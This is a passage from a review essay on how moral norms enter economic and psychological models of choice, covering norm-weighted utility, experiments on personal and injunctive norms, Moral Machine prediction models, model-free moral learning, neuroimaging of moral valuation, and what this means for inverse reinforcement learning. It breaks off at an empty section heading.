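These gaps are at most about half as large as those in the earlier "fair" and "generous" experiment. They are also small compared with the variation between people, since gifts within each group had a standard deviation of more than 2.5 cents. Knowing whether people follow a moral name therefore helps predict the average generosity of a group, but it is little help in predicting how generous any one person is.

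Participants may also have been trying to please the experimenter. Capraro and Rand say that the names they gave the options were cues from the experimenter about what was appropriate, and that they wanted to study the effect of such cues. But a participant eager to please might follow the cue and also give money to a stranger without having any view of their own about what is right, and the Trade-Off Game alone cannot rule this out.

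A moral term may be useful in some economic games but redundant in others. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but each has a safe option that doesn't depend on the other. Capraro, Rodriguez Lara and Ruiz Martos (2020) tested whether moral choices in the Trade-Off Game predict cooperation in the stag hunt, and concluded that a preference for efficiency, rather than for morality, drives cooperation there.

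### Adding a norm to the utility function

If payoffs are not enough, the obvious repair is to add what is missing:

u(a) = v(payoff) + μP(a)

The first part, v, is the value of the money that action a brings. P(a) is the personal norm, a rating of how right the person thinks the action is, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). This is the earlier formula for the ethicist's dinners, with money in place of taste and μ in place of w.

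Some invented ratings show how it handles List's dictators. Suppose a dictator values each dollar at 1 and has a μ of 2. In the ordinary game, she rates giving nothing at −0.6 and giving $2.50 at 0.8. Keeping the $10 is then worth 10 − 1.2 = 8.8, and giving $2.50 is worth 7.5 + 1.6 = 9.1, so she gives. When the experimenter also allows taking, keeping her own money looks acceptable next to theft, and she rates it at 0.2. Keeping is now worth 10 + 0.4 = 10.4, while giving is still worth 9.1. Taking a dollar, which she rates at −1, is worth 11 − 2 = 9. She therefore neither gives nor takes, like many of List's dictators.

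Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber found in 2013 that ratings shift in this way. People considered keeping everything far less inappropriate when taking was possible, and they judged leaving the game more leniently than staying and keeping the money. Krupka and Weber measured the injunctive norm, what a person believes others approve or disapprove of. They paid participants for matching the most common answer, which gives people a reason to report what they think others think. Researchers can't pay for accuracy about a personal norm this way, because there is no outside answer to match.

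Personal and injunctive norms often agree, so it is hard to tell which one drives behaviour. Capraro and Perc argue that it is mainly the personal norm, at least when nobody is watching. In one experiment they cite, advice about the injunctive norm made players in a dictator game more generous only if their choices would be public. In another, people who first had to state what they thought was morally right gave more in the dictator game, and the effect carried over to a prisoner's dilemma. This is decent evidence that thinking about one's own standards changes behaviour, but it doesn't show how well those standards predict what a given person will do. Testing that requires measuring both norms in the same people.

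### Norms rated a month before play

Bašić and Verrina (2020), in *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior*, studied 250 participants in Cologne. In an online session, participants rated every possible action in four games on a six-point scale, once according to their own opinion and once according to society's. Between 23 and 30 days later, they came to a laboratory and played the games, which nobody had told them beforehand they would do.

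The four games were the dictator game, a version of it in which 40% of any gift is lost as a tax, the ultimatum game, and a third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can pay to reduce a stingy dictator's earnings. Personal and injunctive ratings correlated strongly, at 0.65 to 0.76 depending on the game, but a person's two ratings of the same action differed about half the time.

To predict choices, Bašić and Verrina used a conditional logit model, which is the softmax rule with weights to estimate:

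P(a chosen) ∝ exp(b·money(a) + g·S(a) + μ·P(a))

S(a) is the person's rating of the injunctive norm. Setting g to zero gives the formula with a personal norm only. They estimated the following weights for the 127 people who played in private:

| Weight on | Dictator | Dictator with tax | Ultimatum | Punishment | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, per euro (b) | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
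| Injunctive norm (g) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Personal norm (μ) | 1.40 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

All of these weights differ reliably from zero except the one on the injunctive norm in the ultimatum game. Dividing the others by the weight on money converts them to euros. Across all games, moving an action from the bottom of someone's personal scale to the top increased its appeal as much as an extra €4.20 would. The same move on the injunctive scale was worth about €2.30. These are large amounts for games with about €10 at stake.

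The other 123 participants knew they would have to stand up at the end, say their first names and read their choices aloud. The weight on the injunctive norm roughly tripled in this group, while the weight on the personal norm hardly changed. This suggests that the two ratings measure different things, since an audience should otherwise have affected both weights alike.

Bašić and Verrina then compared this model with two simpler ones, each containing money and only one of the norms. They ran the comparison for each game and for all games together, in private and in public, making ten comparisons in all. The model with both norms scored best in nine of the ten on the Akaike criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra terms. On the Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra terms more heavily here, it scored best in five, the model with only the personal norm in four and the model with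 only the injunctive norm in one.

The private dictator game had eleven possible gifts, so guessing at random gives each a probability of 9.1%. The reported fit implies that the model with money and the injunctive norm typically gave a probability of 15.0% (the geometric mean) to the gift a person actually chose. This rises to 16.1% for money and the personal norm, and 16.4% with both norms. The personal norm helps, but the models still don't capture most of what makes one dictator differ from another. Bašić and Verrina also measured fit on the same choices they had used to estimate the weights, which usually overstates how well a model predicts.

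An alternative explanation is that people who have called an equal split the right choice may feel obliged to make it, to be consistent. The month's delay and the long online session, which had more than 80 items, were meant to prevent this. The results also held when Bašić and Verrina removed participants who said they remembered their answers well. To test whether people were performing for the researchers, they ran a new experiment with 208 participants, some of whom made choices that could not be linked to their names or faces. The personal norm mattered about as much for these participants as for the others. This partly answers the worry about the Trade-Off Game, since people are probably not just trying to look good if they act on their personal norms even when no researcher can identify them.

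A harder objection is that the ratings just measure preferences. A participant who wants to keep the money may rate keeping it as appropriate, and the "norm" would then predict the choice only because it reflects that preference. Bašić and Verrina reply that money and the injunctive norm would then have had little left to explain, yet both kept substantial weights. That isn't decisive, because six-point ratings are so coarse that even a pure measure of preference would leave something for money to explain. Their other tests are more persuasive. People quite often chose actions they had rated poorly, and when Bašić and Verrina dropped each person's highest-rated actions, up to the top three, the ratings still predicted choices among the rest.

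The ratings also don't look like simple excuses. In the ordinary dictator game, people's own standards were more lenient about keeping money than the standards they attributed to society, but in games about lying or giving to charity, their own standards were stricter. People inventing excuses would have reported more lenient standards for themselves in those games too.

Still, the study only measured norms, so a stable trait could explain both the ratings and the choices. For example, a selfish person may have sincerely believed for years that keeping the money is fine. The Trade-Off Game experiments did change what people saw as right, and their behaviour changed accordingly, but the experiments used crude names for the options and never measured each player's norm. Together, the two lines of work make a good case that knowing what people consider right improves predictions of what they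 do.

### Moral principles in the Moral Machine

The games above involve at most a few hundred people per experiment. The Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars, collected roughly forty million decisions from people in more than two hundred countries. Each player sees a car that cannot stop and decides which of two groups it should kill. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) tested how well simple models could predict about 12.5 million of these decisions, all from cases where the car is empty and both groups are pedestrians.

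Their models give each side of the road a value and apply the softmax rule. The value of a side is

v(side) = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

The first sum adds a utility u for each character on that side, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. The second adds a weight λ for each moral principle that applies to that side. Agrawal and colleagues fitted the models on 80% of the decisions and tested them on the rest, a stricter test than Bašić and Verrina's.

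A model that counted every character equally predicted 57.1% of the test decisions. One with separate utilities for all twenty types of character predicted 73.2%. Adding two principles, a penalty for making the car swerve and a penalty for pedestrians who cross illegally, raised accuracy to 76.3%. A neural network that received only the raw facts of each dilemma reached 77.4%.

Agrawal and colleagues then looked for dilemmas where the network predicted choices much better than the choice model. In one, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, but it can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. In the data, 77.9% of players saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7% and the choice model 41.1%, because the choice model's two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. They therefore added a principle that applies whenever a dilemma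 sets humans against animals. With this and five similar principles, such as one for old against young, the choice model reached 77.1%, just short of the network.

A longer follow-up by the same three researchers, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), repeated the cycle several times on 15.2 million decisions. Its final choice model matched the network's accuracy of 76.8%. Predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time, because players disagree.

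The procedure also revealed some specific moral attitudes. People favoured humans over animals less strongly when the humans were criminals. In a new experiment, participants saved criminals rather than a dog from the car 11 to 28% less often than they saved other people. Players also blamed children less for crossing illegally, unless an adult was with them.

Adding six principles clearly improved the choice model, but the network predicted just as well without them. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the network those principles as extra inputs, its predictions improved on small datasets but not on large ones, which suggests that with enough data it had already learned them from the raw facts. The choice models predicted better than the network on small datasets, but the network overtook them somewhere above 100,000 decisions.

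Unlike the money games, the Moral Machine gives its players no stake in the outcome, and every weight in the model is arguably a moral one, including the utility of a girl or a dog. The results therefore show that people follow rules as well as adding up lives, but they are little evidence of what happens when a person's morals compete with their appetite, as they do in the cafeteria.

### Can a flexible predictor do without the term?

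The network did not need a moral term because its inputs contained everything the principles depended on, including who was in the road and who was crossing illegally. In the Trade-Off Game, a network would need the wording of the options as input. Given only the payoffs, it would fail however much data it had, because the payoffs are the same whether the efficient option is called "be generous" or the equitable one is called "be fair".

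Capraro and colleagues conclude from such cases that economics is moving towards language-based preferences, where utility depends on how people describe an action as well as on what it pays. They suggest that sentiment analysis, which scores the emotional tone of a text by computer, could help estimate the utility people attach to a description. They also cite experiments in which morally loaded words in the instructions changed how much dictators gave, an effect explained by a change in what the dictators thought was right.

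On that account, the moral rating is an intermediate step between words and choice, and a predictor with enough examples could skip it. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing presumably doesn't need a variable P to learn that people like to choose options called "fair". The prediction claim is therefore correct only in a weaker form, which is that a good predictor needs information about what people consider right but doesn't need to store it in a separate term. The term is most useful when data are scarce or when someone wants to see why the model predicts what it does.

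It could also help with new situations, but only if someone can say what P will be there. A researcher who has to ask people for fresh ratings every time the menu changes can explain List's dictators afterwards and could not have predicted them. Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, tries to fill this gap by calculating the ratings. He starts from a utility function that economists had already proposed:

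u(x) = (1 − κ)·π(x, others) + κ·π(x, x, …, x)

Here π is the person's payoff and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part is the payoff given what others actually do. The second is the payoff if everyone did the same as this person, much as in Kant's categorical imperative. Juan-Bartroli shows that this function is equivalent to one with a payoff and a norm, where the norm rates an action by how well a person would do if everybody chose it. The action with the best result under that assumption gets 1 and the worst gets −1.

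In Capraro and Rand's prisoner's dilemma, each player would get 20 cents if everyone handed over the money and 10 cents if everyone kept it, so handing it over is rated 1 and keeping it is rated −1. For the dictator game, Juan-Bartroli has the person imagine an equal chance of playing either role, similar to Harsanyi's impartial observer. Juan-Bartroli also assumes that each extra dollar is worth slightly less than the one before.

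Suppose each player in List's game values an amount of money at its square root. Giving $2.50 leaves both players with $7.50. This is the best rule for someone who doesn't know which player they will be, so it gets a rating of 1. Without the option to take, no rule is worse than keeping everything, which gets −1. When taking a dollar is allowed, it becomes the worst rule, and the rating of keeping everything rises to about 0.02. This calculation, which needs no questionnaire, reproduces the shift that Krupka and Weber observed.

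Juan-Bartroli's calculated ratings only partly matched the ones he collected in a laboratory. The theory correctly predicted which action people would find more appropriate in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. It also implies that in the dictator game, giving away everything is just as inappropriate as keeping everything, but participants did not rate the two equally. They called an equal split the most appropriate choice even when the dictator had done more of the work, which the theory does not predict. They also approved of contributing to a common pot when each contribution wasted money. Juan-Bartroli concludes that imagining "what if everyone did that?" is only part of how people judge, and he extends the theory to include social preferences.

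The basic version of the calculation explains the change in ratings in List's game but not the change in choices, because its utility function still ranks the original options in the same order after the new one appears. Juan-Bartroli has to modify the function to explain both. The calculated ratings also depend only on payoffs, so they would be the same whatever names were used in the Trade-Off Game. Participants' ratings reversed when the names changed, so the calculation leaves out at least some of what makes a moral term informative.

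### What the ratings can and cannot stand for

Bašić and Verrina could estimate μ because they had asked people for P. An observer who saw only the laboratory choices could not have distinguished a strict norm with a small μ from a mild norm with a large μ. Estimating a moral weight from choices alone requires assumptions about what people regard as right, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have had to make such assumptions. The evidence that moral terms improve predictions therefore comes mostly from studies that used more than behaviour to obtain the term.

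A rating on a six-point scale is also very different from a considered judgement. The online session in Cologne lasted between 20 and 35 minutes, so participants spent less than half a minute per item on average, including time spent reading the instructions. Schwitzgebel's ethicist gave her verdict on meat far more thought. Her verdict may predict what she eats no better than a quick rating would, and may well predict it worse, but an assistant meant to serve her has more reason to respect the verdict.

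In the Trade-Off Game, about three people in ten chose differently because one option was called "be generous", even though the outcomes were the same. This may be reasonable, since the choice between equality and a larger total is close, and a hint can settle a close choice. But it is hard to treat their choices as what they would say about fairness after an evening's thought. Nobody asked the participants whether they thought their moral judgements should have influenced their choices more.

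## Does moral choice use a separate mental process?

When the ethicist chooses between a burger and lentils, she has to weigh taste against moral wrong. According to what neuroscientists call the common-currency hypothesis, her brain puts both on a single scale of value and picks the option with the higher total, using the same process that compares two desserts or two salaries. The formula taste(a) + w·m(a) fits this hypothesis well because it adds moral and non-moral quantities as if they were in the same units. On the rival account, moral choice has its own processes.

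Everyday experience gives each account some support. People give up money to do what they think is right, and it is hard to see how they decide how much without some common scale. But Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, point out that many people are outraged when a car maker or a health service puts a price on a human life. Raising the price would do little to reduce that outrage. Ugazio and colleagues add that separate processes would still allow comparison, since the brain could value lives and money separately and bring the results together only when it has to.

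A "separate process" can mean a different calculation, or the same calculation in a different part of the brain. Researchers look for the first mainly in people's choices and for the second in brain scans, and the two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions.

### Learned values and expected outcomes

Psychologists used to describe moral judgement as a contest between emotion and reasoning. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a different division, drawn from research on how machines and animals learn. Ayars (2016) sets out Cushman's account and then criticises it in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*

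The usual test case is a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In the switch version, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley, but about 90% say pushing the man is wrong, although both actions kill one person to save five.

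Cushman explains the difference with two ways of valuing an action. In model-based learning, a person has a model of how the world works, uses it to predict what each action will lead to, and chooses the action with the best expected outcome. In model-free learning, the person attaches a value to the action itself, according to how it has turned out in the past. After each experience, the value moves part of the way towards the latest result:

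new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, α is 0.3, and every push ends in tears and a scolding worth −10. The value falls to −3 after the first push, −5.1 after the second and about −6.6 after the third. Eventually pushing feels bad in itself, without the child having to think about the tears.

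On the footbridge, the model-based calculation compares one death with five and favours pushing. The model-free value of pushing does not depend on the trolley and is strongly negative because earlier pushes turned out badly, so the bystander feels torn and usually refuses. In the switch version, the calculation again favours saving five, but flipping switches has rarely led to harm, so little learned aversion opposes it.

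People can also learn values for more abstract actions, such as deciding to harm someone in order to achieve something else, which has usually gone badly too. This would explain why they object more to harm used as a means than to harm that is a side effect. The plan on the bridge works only if the trolley hits the man, whereas the plan with the switch would work even better if the side track were empty.

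Some of the evidence comes from people doing harmless things that look harmful. In one of Cushman's experiments, participants pointed a fake gun at an experimenter or smacked a baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of aversion, although they knew they were hurting nobody. The reaction was weaker when they only watched someone else do it, so imagining the usual injury does not explain it. In another study, people who said they would be upset by actions like stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several. Their expected distress at seeing a footballer break a leg did not predict their answers.

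Cushman's account has two systems, but neither is specifically moral. Rats that learn to press a lever for food while hungry will sometimes keep pressing it when they are full, which is an example of model-free learning. In the cafeteria, the roles of the two systems may even be reversed. Years of good burgers have given ordering one a high learned value, while the ethicist's objection depends on thinking about what happens to the cattle. An observer therefore can't identify her moral judgments by working out which system produced them.

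### Aversion without judgement

Ayars's main objection is that people dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. In her example, Sam goes to his favourite café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. The café now has a very negative learned value for Sam, and he may never go back, but he doesn't think other people are immoral for drinking coffee. The participants with the fake gun presumably didn't think they were doing wrong either. Similarly, the man who still feels guilty about working on Sundays doesn't believe it is wrong.

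Something else must turn an aversion into a moral judgement. Ayars suggests that people recognise that an action breaks a moral rule, and that the aversion perhaps gives the rule its force. Cushman could accept this combination, but his account would lose some of its appeal, which was that it explained moral judgement through ordinary learning, without requiring people to hold complicated rules in their minds.

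Ayars also doubts that the aversion to pushing comes from experience. If it did, boys should learn a stronger aversion to physical violence than girls, because they take part in and watch more of it. Yet in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several. Children as young as three condemn pushing the man. Adults condemn pushing him with a long pole just as much, though few are likely to have learned from experience that this causes harm.

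These comparisons are indirect, as Ayars acknowledges. Boys and girls differ in many other ways, and a little exposure to pushing may be enough to teach almost everyone the same lesson. The café example is more damaging because it doesn't depend on anyone's history. But it shows only that learned aversion, which could still influence what people do, is not enough for a moral judgement.

### Learning from harm to others

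Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, measured the two kinds of learning directly. Participants first chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own second pair of pictures about 70% of the time and to the other picture's pair the rest of the time. Participants then chose from the second pair, and the outcome was either a painful electric shock or no shock. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant and in others for a stranger, and the experimenters delivered 10% of them at the end.

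The rare transitions distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose someone chooses the first picture, is unexpectedly taken to the pair that usually follows the second picture, and gets a shock. A model-free learner now avoids the first picture, because choosing it ended in a shock. A model-based learner chooses it again, because it usually leads away from the pair where the shock occurred.

The 36 people in the analysis made 9,792 choices and used a mixture of both. In the best-fitting model, the model-based part had a weight of 0.55 when the shocks were for the participants themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. Most of the difference arose because people abandoned their first choice more often after hurting the stranger than after hurting themselves, however the shock had come about. They were probably not just paying less attention when the shocks were for the stranger,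 because they did not respond faster and a separate analysis found no drop in their model-based learning.

The same learning model fitted both conditions best, and only this weight clearly differed between them, by a modest 0.10. People therefore seem to learn about harm to others and harm to themselves with the same calculation, weighted slightly differently. However, the brain scans showed some model-free signals that differed between the stranger and the self, in the thalamus and caudate, two structures deep in the brain.

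Participants in this task chose between meaningless pictures, so they never had to decide what was right. In 2025, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues replaced the first choice with a moral dilemma in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*. A runaway wagon full of explosives and pathogens could go left, where it might infect about 100 people with a disease that kills 2% of them, or right, where it might kill a colleague. The track on the right was closed, and employees had a duty to obey closure signs, so going left followed the rules but put more lives at risk. A faulty computer sent the wagon down the track participants hadn't chosen 30% of the time, and either track could turn out well or badly.

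The 130 participants faced this dilemma 125 times. When the wagon had gone where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good outcome and 87.0% after a bad one. After a computer error, the figures were 88.6% and 88.7%. A mixture of the two kinds of learning would produce this pattern, because their effects are opposite after an error and can cancel out. The average weight on model-based learning was 45%.

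People seem to adjust how much they rely on rules according to how well doing so has worked, although the effect is small and most participants usually stuck with their previous choice. Tahmasebi and colleagues say they can't entirely rule out that participants learned something narrower, such as which key to press. If people do adjust their reliance on rules, an observer should be careful about treating rule-following as a value. Someone may follow a rule because they think it is binding, or because their own attempts to weigh consequences have gone badly.

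### What brain scans show

Most of the brain studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity. Ugazio and colleagues scanned 25 students while they made two kinds of choice. In the financial task, the students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to end a coma patient's life support and use the organs to save between one and ten other people. The patient's criminal record varied from nothing to serial murder. One formula described both tasks:

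value of waiting = francs / (1 + K·T)

value of the sacrifice = lives / (1 + K·D)

T is the student's own rating of how long the delay felt, and D is based on their rating of the patient's record. K measures how strongly these ratings discount the francs or the lives, and each student has a separate K for each task. For example, with a K of 0.01 and a delay rated at 50, an offer of 120 francs is worth 80 francs.

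The formula fitted both sets of choices very well, but a student's K for money did not predict their K for lives. Ugazio and colleagues take this as a hint that the two valuations are independent. With only 25 students, however, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The scan results were mixed. Activity in three areas rose with the value of sparing the patient. One was the right temporoparietal junction, a region above and behind the ear that is often active when people think about other minds. These links were stronger than those with the value of money. Activity in other areas, including the anterior insula, rose with the value of saving the group, but these links were not reliably stronger than those for money. Ugazio and colleagues conclude that moral valuation has a specific component and a general one that it shares with financial choice.

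The evidence for the general component is weaker. Failing to find a difference doesn't establish a shared signal, and when the team looked for areas that tracked both kinds of value, they found none. Also, the value of sparing the patient is the value of the sacrifice with its sign reversed, so the "specific" and "general" signals follow the same number in opposite directions. Choices about the patient differ from choices about money in more than morality, since they also involve other people and medicine, and Ugazio and colleagues say their design can't identify which difference matters.

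In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026) removed some of these differences by using the same pictures for both tasks. Their 53 participants saw pairs of scenes, such as a robbery or a sports match, in 320 trials. In half the trials they chose the picture that showed the worse moral violation, and in the other half the picture that covered more of a grey background. The researchers selected and edited the pictures so that wrongness and size were unrelated.

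They described the choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then responds. The average speed is

δ = k·E

where E is the difference between the two pictures in wrongness or size, and k is how efficiently the person uses it. The same version of the model fitted both tasks best. People's settings in one task also correlated with their settings in the other, at between 0.45 and 0.68.

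No brain area responded reliably to difficulty in both tasks. When two violations were close in severity, activity rose in the back part of the right temporoparietal junction and in two areas of the prefrontal cortex. When two pictures were close in size, activity rose in visual areas and fell in the front part of the right temporoparietal junction. However, the areas that were more active during slow responses were largely the same in both tasks. Zhu and colleagues see the different responses to difficulty as support for the social brain hypothesis, that life in groups shaped special circuits for dealing with other people.

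That hypothesis is about social life in general, and the experiment doesn't separate moral thinking from social thinking. To judge a robbery, a person has to work out who is doing what to whom, but they don't need to do this to judge the size of the picture. Zhu and colleagues considered a social control task, such as judging the gender or race of a face, but worried that it would prompt moral thinking too. The participants also had nothing at stake, because they were comparing other people's wrongs and not deciding whether to commit one themselves.

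Ambrase, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, combined 149 studies of moral, risky and ambiguous choice, with 3,625 participants. They separated two comparisons that earlier reviews had often mixed. The first is between brain activity during a task of interest and during a control task. The second is between opposite choices within the same task, such as sacrificing someone and refusing to.

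When the control task also required a decision, the moral experiments contributed most to clusters in areas such as the precuneus and the left angular gyrus, which belong to a network for understanding other people. Experiments on risk and ambiguity contributed most to the clusters in the right insula and part of the cingulate cortex. But when opposite choices were compared, activity clustered in the caudate, which helps process rewards. The moral experiments supplied almost a third of the evidence for that cluster, about what one would expect if their results resembled the rest, since they were 20 of the 65 experiments. It is plausible that people use social brain areas to understand a moral situation and more general ones to choose what to do about it.

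None of this settles whether moral choice uses a separate calculation. In Zhu and colleagues' study, one model fitted both tasks even though brain activity differed between them, so different activity doesn't imply a different calculation. Overlapping activity doesn't prove a shared process, because fMRI averages over many neurons, and two separate groups of neurons in one region would look like one. Scans also show only correlations. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the right prefrontal cortex changed how people resolved conflicts between money and fairness. These experiments are better evidence that the region matters to such choices, but it may matter just as much when dieters choose what to eat.

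### Do people judge others as they choose for themselves?

In the cafeteria, morality competes with something the ethicist wants. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, review experiments with that sort of conflict, in which people chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The shocks went either to the chooser or to a stranger. The value of the more harmful option is

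V(harm) = (1 − κ)·Δm − κ·Δs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the extra shocks and κ the person's aversion to causing harm. A softmax rule turns this value into a probability of choosing the option. Someone with a κ of 0.3 accepts an extra shock for about 0.43 units of money, and someone with a κ of 0.7 wants about 2.33. On average, people had a higher κ for the stranger than for themselves, so they demanded more money to hurt someone else.

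This model puts money and pain on one scale, as the common-currency hypothesis would suggest. In the scans of the people who were most protective of the stranger, the dorsal striatum, a reward area, responded less to money they would gain by hurting the stranger. These people did not show unusually strong responses to the stranger's pain. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral norms make selfish actions less tempting in the first place. If the ethicist were like these participants, her scruples would make the burger less appealing, and a modeller would have to let the moral term change the value of the taste as well as subtract from the total.

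In another experiment, participants first made such choices and then rated how blameworthy other people's choices were. They blamed others more when the harmful option caused more pain, and less when it brought more profit. Participants who had been more reluctant to hurt the stranger also gave more weight to pain and less to profit when blaming others. People thus seem to weigh pain and profit both when they choose and when they judge others' choices.

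That doesn't mean people hold themselves to the standard they apply to others. Even if everyone blamed other people for trades they would accept themselves, the most scrupulous choosers could still be the strictest judges. For future research, Yu and colleagues propose measuring hypocrisy by comparing the price at which a person would cause a shock with the price at which they judge it acceptable. Their model also implies that people will blame others more than themselves for the same profitable harm, because they care less about other people's profits and so see them as less of an excuse. The ethicist who calls her own burger wrong doesn't have this double standard, although she is a hypocrite in the sense that she does what she condemns.

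### Does time to reflect change moral choices?

According to the older theory, which the psychologist Joshua Greene developed, quick emotional reactions forbid killing, while slower reasoning favours saving more lives. If so, people who can't think properly should be less willing to sacrifice one person for five, and slower to decide to do it. In an early test described in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from 2025, participants read dilemmas on a screen while digits scrolled underneath, and some also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This extra task slowed their decisions to sacrifice someone, as the theory had predicted.

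Later tests have given the theory less support. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people answered dilemmas under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The hurried group chose to save the greater number in 48.6% of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%. Greene's theory predicts the opposite, though the difference is small and could easily be chance. A second experiment, which kept people's minds busy with another task, found no reliable effect either.

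*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 results from experiments with 14,003 participants. The experiments gave people a distracting task or a time limit, tired their self-control beforehand, or encouraged them to think in a particular way. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts, but it was not statistically significant, even for dilemmas like the footbridge, which should have suited the theory best.

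Time seems to matter in some other moral choices. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), players of a prisoner's dilemma could punish their partners. Under time pressure, they used less moral punishment, which promotes cooperation, and more antisocial punishment. The title result of *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (2023) fits poorly with the idea that reflection simply moves people from rules towards consequences.

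These experiments also test only very brief reflection. A participant without a time limit gets a few more seconds with a trolley story, far less time than the ethicist gave to the argument against meat. The null results are therefore weak evidence about whether thinking like hers changes people. Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey of professors is more direct evidence, and it gives little reason to expect a large change in behaviour.

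### What a separate process would change in a model

If moral choice did turn out to need a process of its own, a modeller would have to build it into the planner, which turns a reward function into actions. Tahmasebi and colleagues' model gives an idea of what that could look like. It values each option as

Q(a) = ω·Q_outcome(a) + (1 − ω)·Q_learned(a)

and passes the result through a softmax rule. Q_outcome comes from thinking ahead, Q_learned from past experience with the action, and ω is the weight on thinking ahead.

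This planner would allow an explanation of the ethicist's choices that plain softmax choice does not. She may order burgers because she wants them most, or because ordering them has gone well for years. An observer could test which is true if the cafeteria changed its supplier and she knew the burgers were now terrible. She would switch to lentils at once if she was thinking ahead, but if she was acting on learned value, she would keep ordering burgers for a while, like the rats that went on pressing the lever.

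If the test showed that she ate burgers mostly out of habit, the observer might model the habit as a bias in the planner and conclude that she values the animals more. The same treatment is harder to accept in the footbridge case. If a bystander's refusal to push the man also comes from learned values, the observer would have to treat it as a bias too, and an assistant acting for the bystander should push. Many people would say instead that the refusal expresses a belief that nobody may use a person to stop a trolley. The origin of the aversion doesn't settle which reading is right, so the observer would need to know whether the bystander endorses it.

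## How does inverse reinforcement learning handle moral motives?

Standard IRL does not represent moral motives separately. It combines whatever draws a person towards an action, whether taste, habit, guilt or principle, into a single reward and treats everything the reward can't explain as noise. Some researchers instead model people's lapses as biases in the planner and infer the reward after accounting for those biases. Others represent moral content explicitly, as rules or as a separate reward for each value.

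### One reward for every motive

Suppose a charity keeps sending a man the same letter asking for $4, and he gives half the time. An observer assumes softmax choice with a sensitivity of 1 per dollar. If v is the dollar value of all his non-monetary reasons to give, then

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 − v))

This equals one half only when v is 4, so his other motives exactly make up for the lost money. A standard IRL model stops there. But v could have two parts,

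v = c + w·m

where c is his concern for the recipient and w·m is the same moral term as in the ethicist's formula, with m rated from −1 to 1. Pure concern for the recipient, with c at 4, fits his record perfectly. Pure concern for rightness, with w at 4 and m at 1, fits it just as well, and so does any mixture that adds up to 4.

Now the charity rewrites its letter. The recipient gets as much as before, but the new wording halves the donor's rating of giving, so m falls to 0.5.

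| What moves him | c | w | P(give), old letter | P(give), new letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the recipient | 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both equally | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Concern for rightness | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

An observer with a single number for v would predict 0.50 in every case. If the man then gave in response to only one of the next ten letters, this would favour pure rightness over pure concern by about 39 to 1. But a typical record of donations lists dates and amounts, not the letters, so an observer relying on it would see only that he had become less generous.

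Omitting a moral feature does not harm predictions while that feature stays constant, or while it rises and falls with something already in the model. If larger gifts always seemed more right in proportion to their size, the weight on size would absorb the moral motive and the predictions would still be accurate. Errors appear in situations where that relationship no longer holds. To find the missing feature beforehand, a researcher needs data in which people's views of what is right change while the payoffs stay fixed, as in the Trade-Off Game, or in which the payoffs change while those views stay fixed. For example, if a sponsor doubled what the recipient receives, c would rise from 4 to 8 and the first man's rate of giving would rise to 0.98. The third man would still give half the time, as long as he thought giving no more right than before.

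The people an observer learns from may also have had moral motives that other motives outweighed. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) describe a simulated shopper who can buy a trinket for $30 or steal it. The trinket is worth $60 to the shopper, and being caught carries a penalty of 100. Buying is therefore worth 30, and stealing is worth more if the chance of being caught is below 30%. An IRL system that watches this shopper steal will learn to shoplift. If the chance of being caught is 10%, stealing is worth 50, so the theft shows only that any scruples the shopper had were worth less than 20, and the observer can't tell whether the shopper felt terrible about stealing or felt nothing.

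### Lapses as biases in the planner

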